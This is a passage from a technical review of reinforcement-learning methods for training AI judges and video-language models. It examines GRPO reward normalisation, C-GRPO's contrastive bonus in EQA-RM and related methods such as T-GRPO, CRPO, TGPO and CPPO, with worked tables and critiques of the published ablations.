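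Hinted critiques still help somewhat. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 68.8 over four benchmarks. The average fell to 68.0 without hinted critiques and to 67.4 without unhinted ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, relied entirely on hints for the first stage of training. They told a strong model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which response was preferred and had it explain why. They needed only about 8,700 such examples. RM-R1's own prompt tells the judge to solve a mathematics or coding problem before comparing the responses, which should leave less room for shortcuts.

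Accuracy also depends on what the critiques cover. Zhang, Miao and colleagues compared detailed descriptions of the image with critiques that mentioned only important omissions and clear errors. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy was 67.3% with no explanation, 57.0% with descriptions and 70.9% with critiques. For InternVL-4B, the figures were 67.9%, 62.4% and 71.4%. A long description is more likely to include a false statement about the image, which the judge then learns from.

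They next had the judge write new explanations, kept those that separated right answers from wrong ones by a suitable margin, and trained the judge on them. Over two rounds, accuracy on hallucination questions rose from 78.5% to 83.6%, but accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 62.3% to 57.9%. Training the judge on its own successful explanations seems to have strengthened what it was already good at.

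### Reinforcement learning on the score

In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge writes its own evaluations and receives a reward for each. EQA-RM, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 all use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares several evaluations of the same item. If the model writes $G$ evaluations with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the *advantage* of evaluation $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)+\epsilon}$$

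where std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes evaluations with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

EQA-RM writes eight evaluations per item. Its reward for an accurate score is

$$R=\max\left(0,\;1-\left(\frac{|s-s^*|}{10}\right)^2\right)$$

and it receives another 1 for following the output format. For a smaller illustration, suppose it evaluates the answer about the chairs four times. The label is 4, and all four evaluations follow the format, so the format reward cancels out.

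| Score | Accuracy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.87 |
| 5 | 0.99 | +0.77 |
| 7 | 0.91 | −0.02 |
| 9 | 0.75 | −1.62 |

The rewards are close together, but dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out. Each evaluation's advantage depends on how it compares with the rest of its group. If the four scores had been 4, 4, 5 and 5, the last two would have received advantages of about −1, even though a 5 received +0.77 in the table. If all four scores had been the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the item, whether the scores were right or wrong.

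Breaking the format lowers the reward by 1, as much as missing the label by ten points, while missing the label by one point lowers it by only 0.01. EQA-RM also receives a bonus that depends on how well it scores intact inputs compared with damaged ones.

GRPO limits sudden changes in two ways. It caps how much credit the model can gain from changing an output's probability in a single update, and it subtracts the usual penalty for drifting from the starting version. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and found the strongest, 0.08, the most stable. When the penalty was too weak, their judge tended to collapse on some kinds of task, such as ordinary chat. They also relied on the penalty to preserve the output format, so they used no format reward. EQA-RM uses a weaker penalty, 0.04, and its format reward.

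### DeepSeek's rule and its ablations

DeepSeek-GRM uses a simpler reward. An evaluation gets +1 if it gives the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. If there is only one response, the score must match the label exactly to get +1. The reward does not depend on the gap between scores, so giving the best response 9 and the other 8 gets the same +1 as giving them 9 and 2.

Liu and colleagues used groups of four evaluations. If one of the four is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero, so easy items waste computation. Liu and colleagues removed the items that a smaller DeepSeek model got right in all three attempts.

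The whole procedure is called *self-principled critique tuning*. DeepSeek-GRM first writes principles suited to the question, such as accuracy or clarity, and then writes a critique that judges by them. The reward depends only on the final scores, but it reinforces everything the model wrote before them, including the principles.

Their ablations, which remove one component at a time, show how much each training stage contributed. The figures are averages over four benchmarks.

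| Supervised training data | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| General instructions and filtered critiques | 68.8 | 69.9 |

Filtered critiques alone gave 68.8, and reinforcement learning alone gave 68.7. Together they gave 69.9, so their benefits overlap. The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on how the judge chooses each token. The table's figures come from always choosing the most probable one. When Liu and colleagues let the judges sample with some randomness instead, a single evaluation averaged 67.8 before reinforcement learning and 67.9 after.

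Reinforcement learning helped most with reasoning, raising accuracy on that part of Reward Bench from 79.2% to 83.8%. The judge's evaluations also grew longer on reasoning tasks, but hardly changed in length for chat and became slightly shorter for safety. The training data mattered at least as much as the method. When Liu and colleagues left out the mathematics preference data, the overall Reward Bench score fell from 86.0 to 83.0, twice the difference that reinforcement learning had made.

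Without self-written principles, the four-benchmark average fell from 69.9 to 67.5. An earlier experiment suggests that principles help only if they are good. When GPT-4o used its own principles, its accuracy on Reward Bench's difficult chat questions barely changed, going from 76.1% to 75.9%. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores. That result overstates how much the principles help, because choosing them required knowing the right answers. But GPT-4o reached 78.1% with principles written by the trained DeepSeek-GRM, so training seems to have taught DeepSeek-GRM to write useful ones.

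Chen, Li and colleagues used the same +1 and −1 rewards for RM-R1 but concluded that reinforcement learning alone didn't bring out the model's full reasoning ability. DeepSeek's result doesn't clearly contradict this, because its version without filtered critiques had still trained on about 1.07 million general instruction examples, and adding the critiques improved it too. EQA-RM's base model has only 2 billion parameters, against DeepSeek-GRM's 27 billion, and reinforcement learning without the supervised stage made it slightly less accurate. A small model probably needs to imitate some competent critiques first, because GRPO can only reinforce evaluations that the model already sometimes produces.

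### Learning from text before images

Chen and colleagues had 697 training items, while Liu and colleagues had 237,000 for reinforcement learning alone. Labelled examples with images or video are expensive, but text preference data is plentiful, so *MSRL* trains a pairwise judge on text first and gradually introduces images.

| Stage | What the judge sees | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text questions and responses | 40,000 written explanations, then 400,000 labelled pairs |
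| Captions | Descriptions in place of images and videos | 19,442 labelled pairs |
| Images and video | The originals | 20,038 labelled pairs |

During the text stage, the researchers freeze the parts of the model that process images. In the caption stage, they give the judge a small extra reward for identifying the type of task, and they include some text-only examples to preserve what it learned from text. Before reinforcement learning with images, they train the judge to apply the reasoning it learned from captions to images. The caption-trained version first writes several explanations for each item. The researchers discard those that disagree with the majority verdict or break the format, then keep the one to which the model assigned the highest confidence. They then train the judge to produce the caption and the explanation from the image itself.

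The final 8-billion-parameter judge scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for a generative baseline with the same base model and multimodal preference data. *MSRL* trained the baseline without written explanations, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to text training. Removing one stage at a time gives a better estimate of text training's effect.

| Version | VL-RewardBench accuracy |
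|---|---|
| Full training | 75.9 |
| Without the text stage | 68.8 |
| Without reinforcement learning on captions | 74.3 |
| Without the transfer from captions to images | 73.4 |
| Without reinforcement learning on images and video | 72.6 |

The text stage matters most, although removing it also removes the 40,000 written explanations that taught the judge how to reason and format its output. The method also depends on GPT-5, a much stronger model, to caption the images, so the judge learned partly from GPT-5's descriptions of them.

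A judge like EQA-RM has to check claims against visual input, so it matters whether practice on text improves that skill. In the 8-billion-parameter judge, the text stage added 12.7 points on general questions but only 4.8 on hallucination, which fits the idea that text teaches a model more about weighing up responses than about examining visual input. The pattern may depend on size, however. The 4-billion-parameter judge improved on its baseline by 15.1 points on hallucination and by only 5.8 on general questions.

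### Training scores from preferences

MSRL's judge is pairwise, whereas EQA-RM is pointwise. Training a pointwise judge usually requires a numerical label for each output, but *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains one from comparisons alone.

The judge evaluates the preferred and rejected responses separately, several times each. An evaluation of the preferred response earns +1 if its score is above the rejected response's average, and −1 otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected response earns +1 if its score is below the preferred response's average. GRPO then computes advantages separately for each response. With four evaluations of each, the result might be as follows:

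| Response | Scores | Average | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 8, 7, 5, 9 | 7.25 | +1, +1, −1, +1 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| Rejected | 6, 4, 8, 5 | 5.75 | +1, +1, −1, +1 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |

The judge learns to avoid critiques that lead it to score the good response 5 or the bad one 8, even though it isn't given the correct score for either response.

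Song and colleagues derived the method from the Bradley–Terry model. Because a generative judge's score varies, they average the Bradley–Terry probability over all pairs of sampled scores:

$$\hat{P}=\frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i^{+}-s_j^{-})}}$$

Here $s_i^{+}$ and $s_j^{-}$ are scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The most direct version of the method uses this probability as the reward, but training with it collapsed. The reward kept growing as the scores moved further apart, even when they were already in the right order. GRPO's normalisation amplified the differences, and the judge drifted towards extreme scores. The simpler +1 and −1 rule avoids this because the reward doesn't increase as the gap widens.

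The quality of the comparisons also matters. Song and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people recorded how strongly they preferred one response over another. Dropping the weak preferences left about 21,000 of more than 40,000 pairs, but raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's average on two benchmarks from 70.7 to 72.9. Requiring a gap of one extra point between the judge's scores when people had called a response "much better" raised the average to 74.0. A version that gave scores without critiques reached 71.6.

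They also compared several judges based on Qwen3-32B. The trained ones all learned from the same 21,000 pairs.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, pointwise | 76.8 | 68.9 | 72.9 |
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| IRPM, pointwise with critiques | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Generative, pairwise | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

IRPM nearly matched the pairwise judge on average, even though it scores each response separately. The scalar model did no better than the untrained judge, perhaps because 21,000 pairs are too few to train a model that can't reason in writing. *CE-RM* (2026) also uses preferences to train a pointwise judge, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on only about 5,700 items. It reports that the judge does especially well at picking the best of many responses.

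IRPM alone wouldn't replace EQA-RM's labels. Its rewards depend on the order of two responses to the same prompt, so they don't make a 7 for one question equivalent to a 7 for another. EQARewardBench requires scores close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so the reward model needs examples of the scale Gemini 2.5 Pro uses. A developer who only wanted to rank an agent's answers wouldn't need that scale. They could use OpenEQA's true answers to sort many of the generated answers into right and wrong, then pair a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question for training.

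## Contrastive training with damaged inputs

A judge can give accurate scores without looking closely at the video. If wrong answers tend to have different wording from right ones, for example, a judge can learn the wording, and ordinary reinforcement learning will reward it just the same. Chen and colleagues designed C-GRPO's bonus, which depends on how the judge scores intact and damaged inputs, to make such shortcuts less profitable. (An unrelated citation-aware training method also has the name C-GRPO.)

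### Shuffled frames, masked patches and jumbled reasoning

C-GRPO damages either the frames or the reasoning trace and leaves the rest of the episode intact.

| Contrast | What C-GRPO does to the item | What it should teach the judge to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Puts the frames in random order | The order of events |
| Spatial | Blanks out patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with a masking ratio of 15% | Fine visual detail |
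| Reasoning | Jumbles the steps of the trace | Whether the argument is coherent |

Some of this damage, such as shuffling the frames, often shouldn't change a good judge's score much. In the chair example, shuffled frames conflict with the trace's description of the camera moving across the room, but they still show whether the chairs are tucked in or pulled out, so the answer stays the same. None of Chen and colleagues' seven question types, which include recognising and locating objects, is about the order of events.

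When the reasoning is jumbled, however, a careful judge should give a lower score, because 40% of each label depends on the quality of the trace. C-GRPO still measures accuracy against the label for the original trace, so a judge that correctly lowers its score for the jumbled version will look less accurate on it. Comparing intact and damaged inputs makes the most sense for this kind of damage.

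### A bonus that is hard to lose

Each evaluation of an intact item earns its usual accuracy reward, 1 − (error/10)², and format reward of 1. C-GRPO then averages the accuracy rewards over the batch, once for the intact items and once for each kind of damage. For damage of type $x$, the bonus is

$$R^x=\begin{cases}0.3 & \text{if } \overline{R_a}\ge 0.95\,\overline{R_a^x}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

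where $\overline{R_a}$ is the average on intact inputs and $\overline{R_a^x}$ is the average on damaged ones. The total reward for evaluation $i$ is

$$R_i=R_{a,i}+R_{f,i}+\frac{R^t+R^s+R^r}{3}$$

where $R_{f,i}$ is the format reward and $t$, $s$ and $r$ stand for the temporal, spatial and reasoning contrasts. Each contrast can add 0.1, so the most the judge can gain from all three is 0.3.

Chen and colleagues write that the judge earns this reward only when it is more accurate on the intact input than on the damaged version, but their formula is more lenient. If the average is 0.80 on intact inputs and 0.84 on damaged ones, the judge still earns the reward, because 0.80 is greater than 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.798. If all its errors were the same size, it would be off by about 4.5 points on intact inputs and 4.0 on damaged ones, yet still be rewarded for noticing damage.

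A judge that ignored the frames would also tend to earn the temporal and spatial bonuses. Its scores would follow the same distribution whether the frames were intact, shuffled or masked, so the two averages would usually be close.

The benchmark results give an idea of how often a judge might miss the bonus. As long as errors stay within ten points, the average accuracy reward equals 1 − RMSE²/100. After supervised fine-tuning, the judge's RMSE was 3.83, for an average reward of about 0.85. At that level, it would miss the bonus only if its RMSE on the damaged inputs were below about 3.19. At the end of training, when its RMSE on intact inputs was 2.95, the threshold would be about 1.98. Damage would therefore have to make the judge much more accurate, although it would sometimes miss the bonus by chance because averages over a few evaluations fluctuate.

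### Subtracting the group average removes the bonus

Under the published equations, the bonus has no effect on training even when the judge earns it, because GRPO compares each evaluation's reward with the average for its group, and C-GRPO gives every evaluation in the group the same bonus. The table shows eight evaluations of the answer about the chairs, which has a label of 4. All eight follow the format, and the judge has earned the full 0.3 bonus.

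| Score | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus | Distance from group average, either way | Advantage, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.99 | 2.29 | +0.06 | +0.72 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.30 | +0.07 | +0.84 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 2.29 | +0.06 | +0.72 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 2.29 | +0.06 | +0.72 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 2.26 | +0.03 | +0.37 |
| 7 | 1.91 | 2.21 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| 8 | 1.84 | 2.14 | −0.09 | −1.05 |
| 9 | 1.75 | 2.05 | −0.18 | −2.11 |

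The bonus raises the group average from 1.93 to 2.23, exactly as much as it raises each reward. It doesn't affect the standard deviation either, because the rewards are as spread out as before. For any bonus $b$ that the whole group shares,

$$\frac{(R_i+b)-\operatorname{mean}(R+b)}{\operatorname{std}(R+b)}=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

The bonus is constant within each group whether the "batch" is one item's evaluations or several items', so C-GRPO should train the judge exactly as GRPO would with only the accuracy and format rewards. Evaluating the damaged copies would use computation without affecting the judge's training.

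The bonus could differ within a group because, according to the paper's appendix, an evaluation must have an accuracy reward of at least 0.1 to receive it, which rules out errors above about 9.5 points. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, only an evaluation that was off by ten points would not receive the bonus. On the 1-to-10 scale in the printed prompts, the largest possible error is nine points, so every readable score would qualify. An evaluation with no readable score might not qualify, but it would already have lost the format reward, so losing the bonus as well would mainly train the model to format its evaluations correctly.

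The code that Chen and colleagues link to may differ from the published equations. If it compares each intact evaluation with its own damaged counterpart, as their prose suggests, only some evaluations in a group could earn the bonus, which would change their relative advantages. A bonus given only to accurate evaluations would also do this. If only scores within two points of the label received the 0.3, the advantage of the 7 in the table would fall from −0.22 to −0.92. The benchmark also counts scores within two points as accurate, so this bonus could raise benchmark accuracy without making the judge more sensitive to damage.

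### How EQA-RM scores with one evaluation

The trained judge did improve. The table shows results when each model evaluates each answer once. EQA-RM trained only on ScanNet footage.

| Judge | Accuracy, ScanNet | Accuracy, HM3D | Accuracy, overall | RMSE, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, the base model | 32.44 | 33.71 | 33.08 | 4.00 |
| The same model after fine-tuning alone | 31.24 | 32.14 | 31.69 | 3.83 |
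| EQA-RM | 45.78 | 39.16 | 42.47 | 2.95 |
| RoVRM | 40.23 | 38.12 | 39.18 | 3.25 |
| VisualPRM | 37.41 | 40.07 | 38.74 | 3.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54.12 | 57.88 | 56.00 | 4.80 |
| GPT-4o | 56.72 | 60.17 | 58.45 | 6.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.33 | 61.25 | 59.79 | 4.34 |

Chen and colleagues adapted two existing visual reward models, RoVRM and VisualPRM, to the task. EQA-RM beats both overall, but its lead comes from tests on the kind of footage it trained on. On HM3D, it is slightly behind VisualPRM and only a point ahead of RoVRM.

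Like GPT-4o, the other two commercial models are far more accurate than EQA-RM with a single evaluation but have higher RMSEs. Gemini 2.5 Flash falls outside the two-point margin less often than EQA-RM, but its errors are much larger when it does. EQA-RM may have learned to avoid extreme scores. The accuracy reward encourages this because the penalty grows with the square of the error. When it is unclear whether an answer deserves a 2 or a 9, a score in between earns the highest reward on average.

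Accuracy on questions about spatial understanding fell from 29.4% for the base model to 26.1% for EQA-RM, although these questions would be a natural place for improvement if C-GRPO had taught the judge to attend to spatial detail. Accuracy also fell on questions about the state of objects, from 29.9% to 22.0%. The largest gains were in locating objects, from 36.8% to 50.8%, and recognising their attributes, from 38.7% to 51.8%.

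However, this breakdown is hard to reconcile with the main results. It covers only ScanNet, which supplied 713 test items, but the percentages reported for the seven categories are possible only if the categories contain at least 923 items in total. With categories of those sizes, EQA-RM's overall accuracy would be about 39%, compared with the 45.8% reported for ScanNet. The drop on spatial questions is therefore weak evidence against the method, but the breakdown does not support the claim that training improved spatial understanding.

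### An ablation that doesn't fit the equations

Chen and colleagues also trained versions of the judge with different combinations of the three contrasts. All the versions below started from the fine-tuned model, which scored 31.69%.

| Contrasts added to the plain rewards | Accuracy | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.65 | 4.04 |
| Temporal | 34.08 | 3.98 |
| Spatial | 29.83 | 4.07 |
| Reasoning | 42.40 | 3.07 |
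| Temporal and spatial | 40.52 | 2.89 |
| Temporal and reasoning | 42.45 | 3.01 |
| Spatial and reasoning | 42.44 | 2.85 |
| All three (EQA-RM) | 42.47 | 2.95 |

If the results are taken at face value, the reasoning contrast accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding it to the plain rewards raises accuracy by 9.75 points, and adding the other two contrasts as well raises it by only another 0.07 points, or about one more correct answer out of 1,536 test items. The researchers suggest that the spatial contrast, which lowers accuracy when used alone, helps when combined with the others because it keeps the judge from relying too much on other cues.

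According to the published equations, though, all eight versions should receive the same training signal, so their results should differ only by chance. The differences look too large for that. With 1,536 test items, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the choice of test items can't explain a gap of nearly ten. Training runs also vary with their random starting conditions, and Chen and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. Sadhu and Cooper (2026) provide some evidence of how much runs can vary. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter video model by GRPO and by supervised fine-tuning, with three random seeds for each. The accuracy gap between the two methods had a standard deviation of only 0.77 points across seeds. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 697 items could be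 less stable, but it would have to be much less stable to account for EQA-RM's gap.

The scores also fall into two oddly separate groups. Three versions score between 29.8% and 34.1%, and the other five score between 40.5% and 42.5%. Alone, the temporal contrast adds little and the spatial contrast lowers accuracy, but together they add almost eight points. It looks more as if some training runs improved substantially and others didn't than as if each reward contributed separately.

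The version trained on the plain rewards may be a poor baseline. Its accuracy reward depends directly on squared error, so training should have reduced its RMSE, but RMSE rose from 3.83 to 4.04. If that run went badly, comparing it with EQA-RM exaggerates the benefit of the contrasts.

All four versions that included the reasoning contrast did well, which is some evidence that it mattered. If chance alone had decided which five of the eight versions did well, all four would have been among them one time in 14. That is suggestive, but the same pattern for either of the other contrasts would have looked just as striking.

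Without the fine-tuning stage, accuracy was 29.83% with plain rewards, 32.81% with the reasoning contrast and 32.09% with all three. Each of these scores was below the untrained base model's.

The most likely explanations are that the code gives the bonus differently from the equations or that the plain run was unusually poor. Retraining the plain version with several seeds would help show which is right, and would take little compute because the model and dataset are so small. Testing the finished judge on damaged episodes would also help, because the published results cover only intact ones and don't show whether EQA-RM gives a jumbled trace a lower score. All the results come from one 2-billion-parameter base model, and a larger model might respond differently.

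### T-GRPO gives its bonus only to correct answers

C-GRPO's temporal contrast resembles T-GRPO, an earlier method that *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduced for training models to answer questions about videos. The model answers each question eight times with the frames in order and four times with them shuffled. If the share of correct answers is at least as high with ordered frames, each correct answer to the ordered video receives an extra reward of 0.3. As in C-GRPO, a tie is enough, so a model that ignores frame order can still receive the bonus.

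Because wrong answers don't get the bonus, subtracting the group average doesn't remove it. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that every wrong answer earns $a$, every correct one earns $b$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers are correct. The group average is $a+p(b-a)$ and the standard deviation is $(b-a)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{(1-p)(b-a)}{(b-a)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

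The gap between the rewards, $b-a$, cancels out. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, whether correct answers earn 1 or 1.3. So when rewards take only two values, T-GRPO's bonus has only a negligible effect, which comes from the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator.

Video-R1's rewards often take more than two values. Correct answers of 320 to 512 tokens earn an extra 0.2, and some tasks, such as reading text in an image, give partial credit. Suppose that only one of the two correct answers has the preferred length. Leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all eight, the advantages are as follows:

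| Answer | Reward without temporal bonus | Reward with it | Advantage without it | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, preferred length | 1.2 | 1.5 | +1.93 | +1.89 |
| Correct, other length | 1.0 | 1.3 | +1.51 | +1.56 |
| Wrong (six answers) | 0 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.58 |

The temporal bonus now changes the advantages slightly, but the change has little to do with time. The bonus reduces the effect of the preferred length, because the same 0.2 is a smaller part of a larger spread of rewards. If some answers broke the output format, the bonus could also make correctness count for more relative to formatting.

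Feng and colleagues nevertheless found that T-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO on all six of their benchmarks, by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Another model classified 75.0% of the T-GRPO model's responses to time-related questions as using temporal reasoning, compared with 60.2% after ordinary GRPO. Results changed little when they varied the bonus between 0.1 and 0.4. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but one would also expect it from a bonus that mostly cancels.

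### Training on the altered video as well

In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same cancellation for two-valued rewards and note that it doesn't apply to every reward based on altered videos. Their alternative, CRPO, trains the model on its answers to both the original and altered videos.

CRPO first uses a text-only model to determine, from each question and its correct answer, whether mirroring the video or playing it backwards would change that answer. Mirroring should change the answer to a question about whether a car moves left or right, but not to one about its colour. In a check of 200 questions, people agreed with 94% of the model's classifications.

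The video model then answers each question eight times for the original video and eight times for the altered one. It earns a reward for each correct answer about the original. For the altered video, it earns a reward for giving a different answer if the answer should change, or the same answer if it shouldn't. The altered videos need no new labels, because when the answer should change, the model only has to give something other than the old answer. Du and colleagues add "None of the above" to the options during training in case none of the others fits the altered video.

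CRPO rewards each answer to the altered video separately, so some answers in the group can succeed while others fail, and those differences remain after normalisation. Correct answers to the original video also earn a small bonus when the model responds well to the altered one, and vice versa. CRPO divides both groups by a shared standard deviation so that scaling each group separately doesn't cancel this bonus.

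Du and colleagues compared the methods using the same base models and training data. Their benchmark, DyBench, contains 1,507 pairs of videos with the same scene and question but different correct answers, such as a flower opening and the same clip in reverse. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both videos. TimeBlind, another team's benchmark, has a similarly strict rule.

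| Training method | DyBench, 4B model | TimeBlind, 4B model | DyBench, 8B model | TimeBlind, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 26.5 | 50.4 | 27.8 |
| GRPO | 48.2 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 30.5 |
| GRPO with twice as many answers | 50.2 | 29.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| T-GRPO | 49.8 | 29.0 | 54.5 | 32.5 |
| CRPO | 54.8 | 31.7 | 58.1 | 36.0 |

T-GRPO beats ordinary GRPO by 1.0 to 2.1 points, but in this comparison it generated eight extra answers per question for the shuffled video. When ordinary GRPO generated sixteen answers to the original video, it matched T-GRPO on TimeBlind and did slightly better on DyBench. Extra computation could account for T-GRPO's advantage, at least for the 4-billion-parameter model.

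CRPO's advantage is larger than extra answers can explain, and an ablation suggests that most of it comes from training on answers to the altered videos. When the model no longer trained on those answers, and the altered videos affected only the bonus for correct answers to the originals, DyBench accuracy fell from 54.8% to 48.8%, close to GRPO's 48.2%. This version gives every correct answer in a group the same bonus, as T-GRPO does, so its small gain over GRPO is consistent with the algebra.

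DyBench somewhat favours CRPO, since two of its three tasks use the same mirroring and reversal as CRPO's training. But CRPO also did best on the third task, which swaps the order of two events, and on TimeBlind. T-GRPO was slightly ahead on DyBench's questions about direction of movement, scoring 21.8% to CRPO's 21.0% with the smaller model.

A similar method for EQA-RM would reward the judge based on the scores it gives to damaged episodes. It might reward the judge for lowering its score when the trace is jumbled, and for keeping it the same when shuffling the frames makes no difference. C-GRPO already produces scores for damaged episodes but uses only their average accuracy.

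### Better answers without better use of order

A model can improve at answering video questions without making more use of frame order. In October 2026, Sadhu and Cooper tested this with four open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They trained the models by GRPO on questions about simulated collisions, on ordering tasks built from real videos, or on a mixture of both. They compared accuracy with frames in order, with frames shuffled and with no frames. Their results bear on the problem that T-GRPO and other bonuses based on shuffling address, but they didn't test any of these bonuses.

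The 41 comparisons of ordered and shuffled frames included some with untrained models, and 38 had confidence intervals that included zero. Ordered frames did better in 22, shuffled frames did better in 17, and two were tied. The intervals were typically about ten points wide, so modest benefits from order could have gone undetected. In one of the three exceptions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 12.4 points higher with ordered frames after training on the collision questions.

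The ordering tasks rewarded the model directly for skills such as putting shuffled clips back in sequence. After this training, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on collision questions rose from 16.2% to 50.5% with ordered frames and from 20.0% to 49.5% with shuffled frames. The trained model therefore answered these questions about as well when the frames were out of order. Its accuracy before training was below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required form.

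Training can raise accuracy even when the model sees no video. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on the collision questions raised its accuracy from 17.1% to 27.6% with no frames, but only from 37.1% to 41.9% with ordered frames, a change small enough to be chance. The same model lost 26.7 and 25.2 points on two sets of questions about real videos. Some of EQA-RM's nine-point gain could likewise be independent of the frames, and testing it with the frames removed would show how much.

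Sadhu and Cooper also warn that shuffling doesn't necessarily destroy the information a question needs, since a viewer can often work out that an intact glass came before a broken one. They suggest rewarding a model for using order only if a different order would change the correct answer, which is close to what CRPO does.

### Keeping the contrast separate from normalisation

Developers can also keep a shared bonus from cancelling by changing how they normalise rewards. *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this for first-person video, which is similar to the footage that EQA-RM judges. Its method, TGPO, has the model answer each question once with shuffled frames, then subtracts the reward for that answer from the reward for each answer to the ordered video. The subtracted amount is the same for every answer in a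 question's group, so ordinary GRPO, which normalises within that group, would remove it. TGPO instead normalises using the average and standard deviation across a mini-batch of many questions.

Suppose a mini-batch has two questions, each with two correct and two wrong answers. With shuffled frames, the model still answers question A correctly but gets question B wrong.

| Answer | Reward after subtraction | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under TGPO |
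|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| A, wrong | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| B, correct | 1 | +1 | +1.41 |
| B, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

GRPO treats the two questions alike. TGPO gives no credit for a correct answer that the model could have reached with shuffled frames, and extra credit for one that it couldn't. Xu and colleagues report that TGPO outperformed earlier reinforcement learning methods on five first-person video benchmarks. C-GRPO's bonus could likewise still affect training if it varied between items and rewards were compared across items.

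Another option is to add the bonus after normalisation. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *FrameGRPO*, give the model different numbers of frames for different attempts at the same question. If every attempt with all the frames fails, a correct answer from fewer frames earns a bonus:

$$\tilde{A}_i=A_i+0.2\,\log\frac{1}{\rho_i}$$

where $A_i$ is the usual advantage and $\rho_i$ is the fraction of frames that the model saw. With half the frames the bonus is about 0.14, and with an eighth of them it is about 0.42. Nothing rescales the advantage afterwards, so the bonus keeps its size.

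With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, varying the frames without the bonus raised accuracy on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in indoor videos, from 34.1% to 34.7%. Adding the bonus raised it to 37.9%, but increasing the bonus from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered it to 34.3%. The size of the bonus matters here, as it should if the bonus affects training, whereas T-GRPO's results barely changed with the size of its bonus. FrameGRPO removes some frames without rearranging the rest, so it doesn't test rewards for using frame order. Sun and colleagues ran their controlled comparison against ordinary GRPO. Their results also include a Video-R1 model, but it was trained differently.

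*CPPO* (Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues, 2026), which works with still images, puts the contrast in the training loss instead of the reward. After the model writes an answer, the method checks how the probabilities the model assigns to each token would change if it saw an altered image. A mild alteration, such as a small rotation or change of colour, should make little difference. Masking 80% of the image or cropping away most of it should make a large difference to any token that describes what the image shows.

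They identify those tokens by looking for the largest increases in the model's uncertainty when the image is heavily damaged. For each one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{-d^{+}/\tau}}{e^{-d^{+}/\tau}+e^{-d^{-}/\tau}}$$

where $d^{+}$ measures how far the probabilities move under the mild alteration, $d^{-}$ measures how far they move under heavy damage, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds. If $\tau$ is 1 and the distances are 0.1 and 1.0, the loss is about 0.34. If the model ignores the image, both distances are zero and the loss is about 0.69. Ignoring the image therefore costs the model something under CPPO, whereas under C-GRPO it would usually still earn the bonus.

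The training objective subtracts this loss, multiplied by a small weight, from GRPO's usual objective. Since the loss isn't part of the reward, GRPO's normalisation can't remove it. CPPO applies it only to answers with a positive advantage, to avoid strengthening mistaken descriptions of the image.

Rezaei and colleagues also checked that their alterations had the intended effect. On four benchmarks, the mild ones lowered the base model's average accuracy by less than 1.5 points, and the heavy ones by more than 14 points. Chen and colleagues report no similar check for C-GRPO. Its masking ratio is only 15%, so the masked frames may often still show everything the judge needs.

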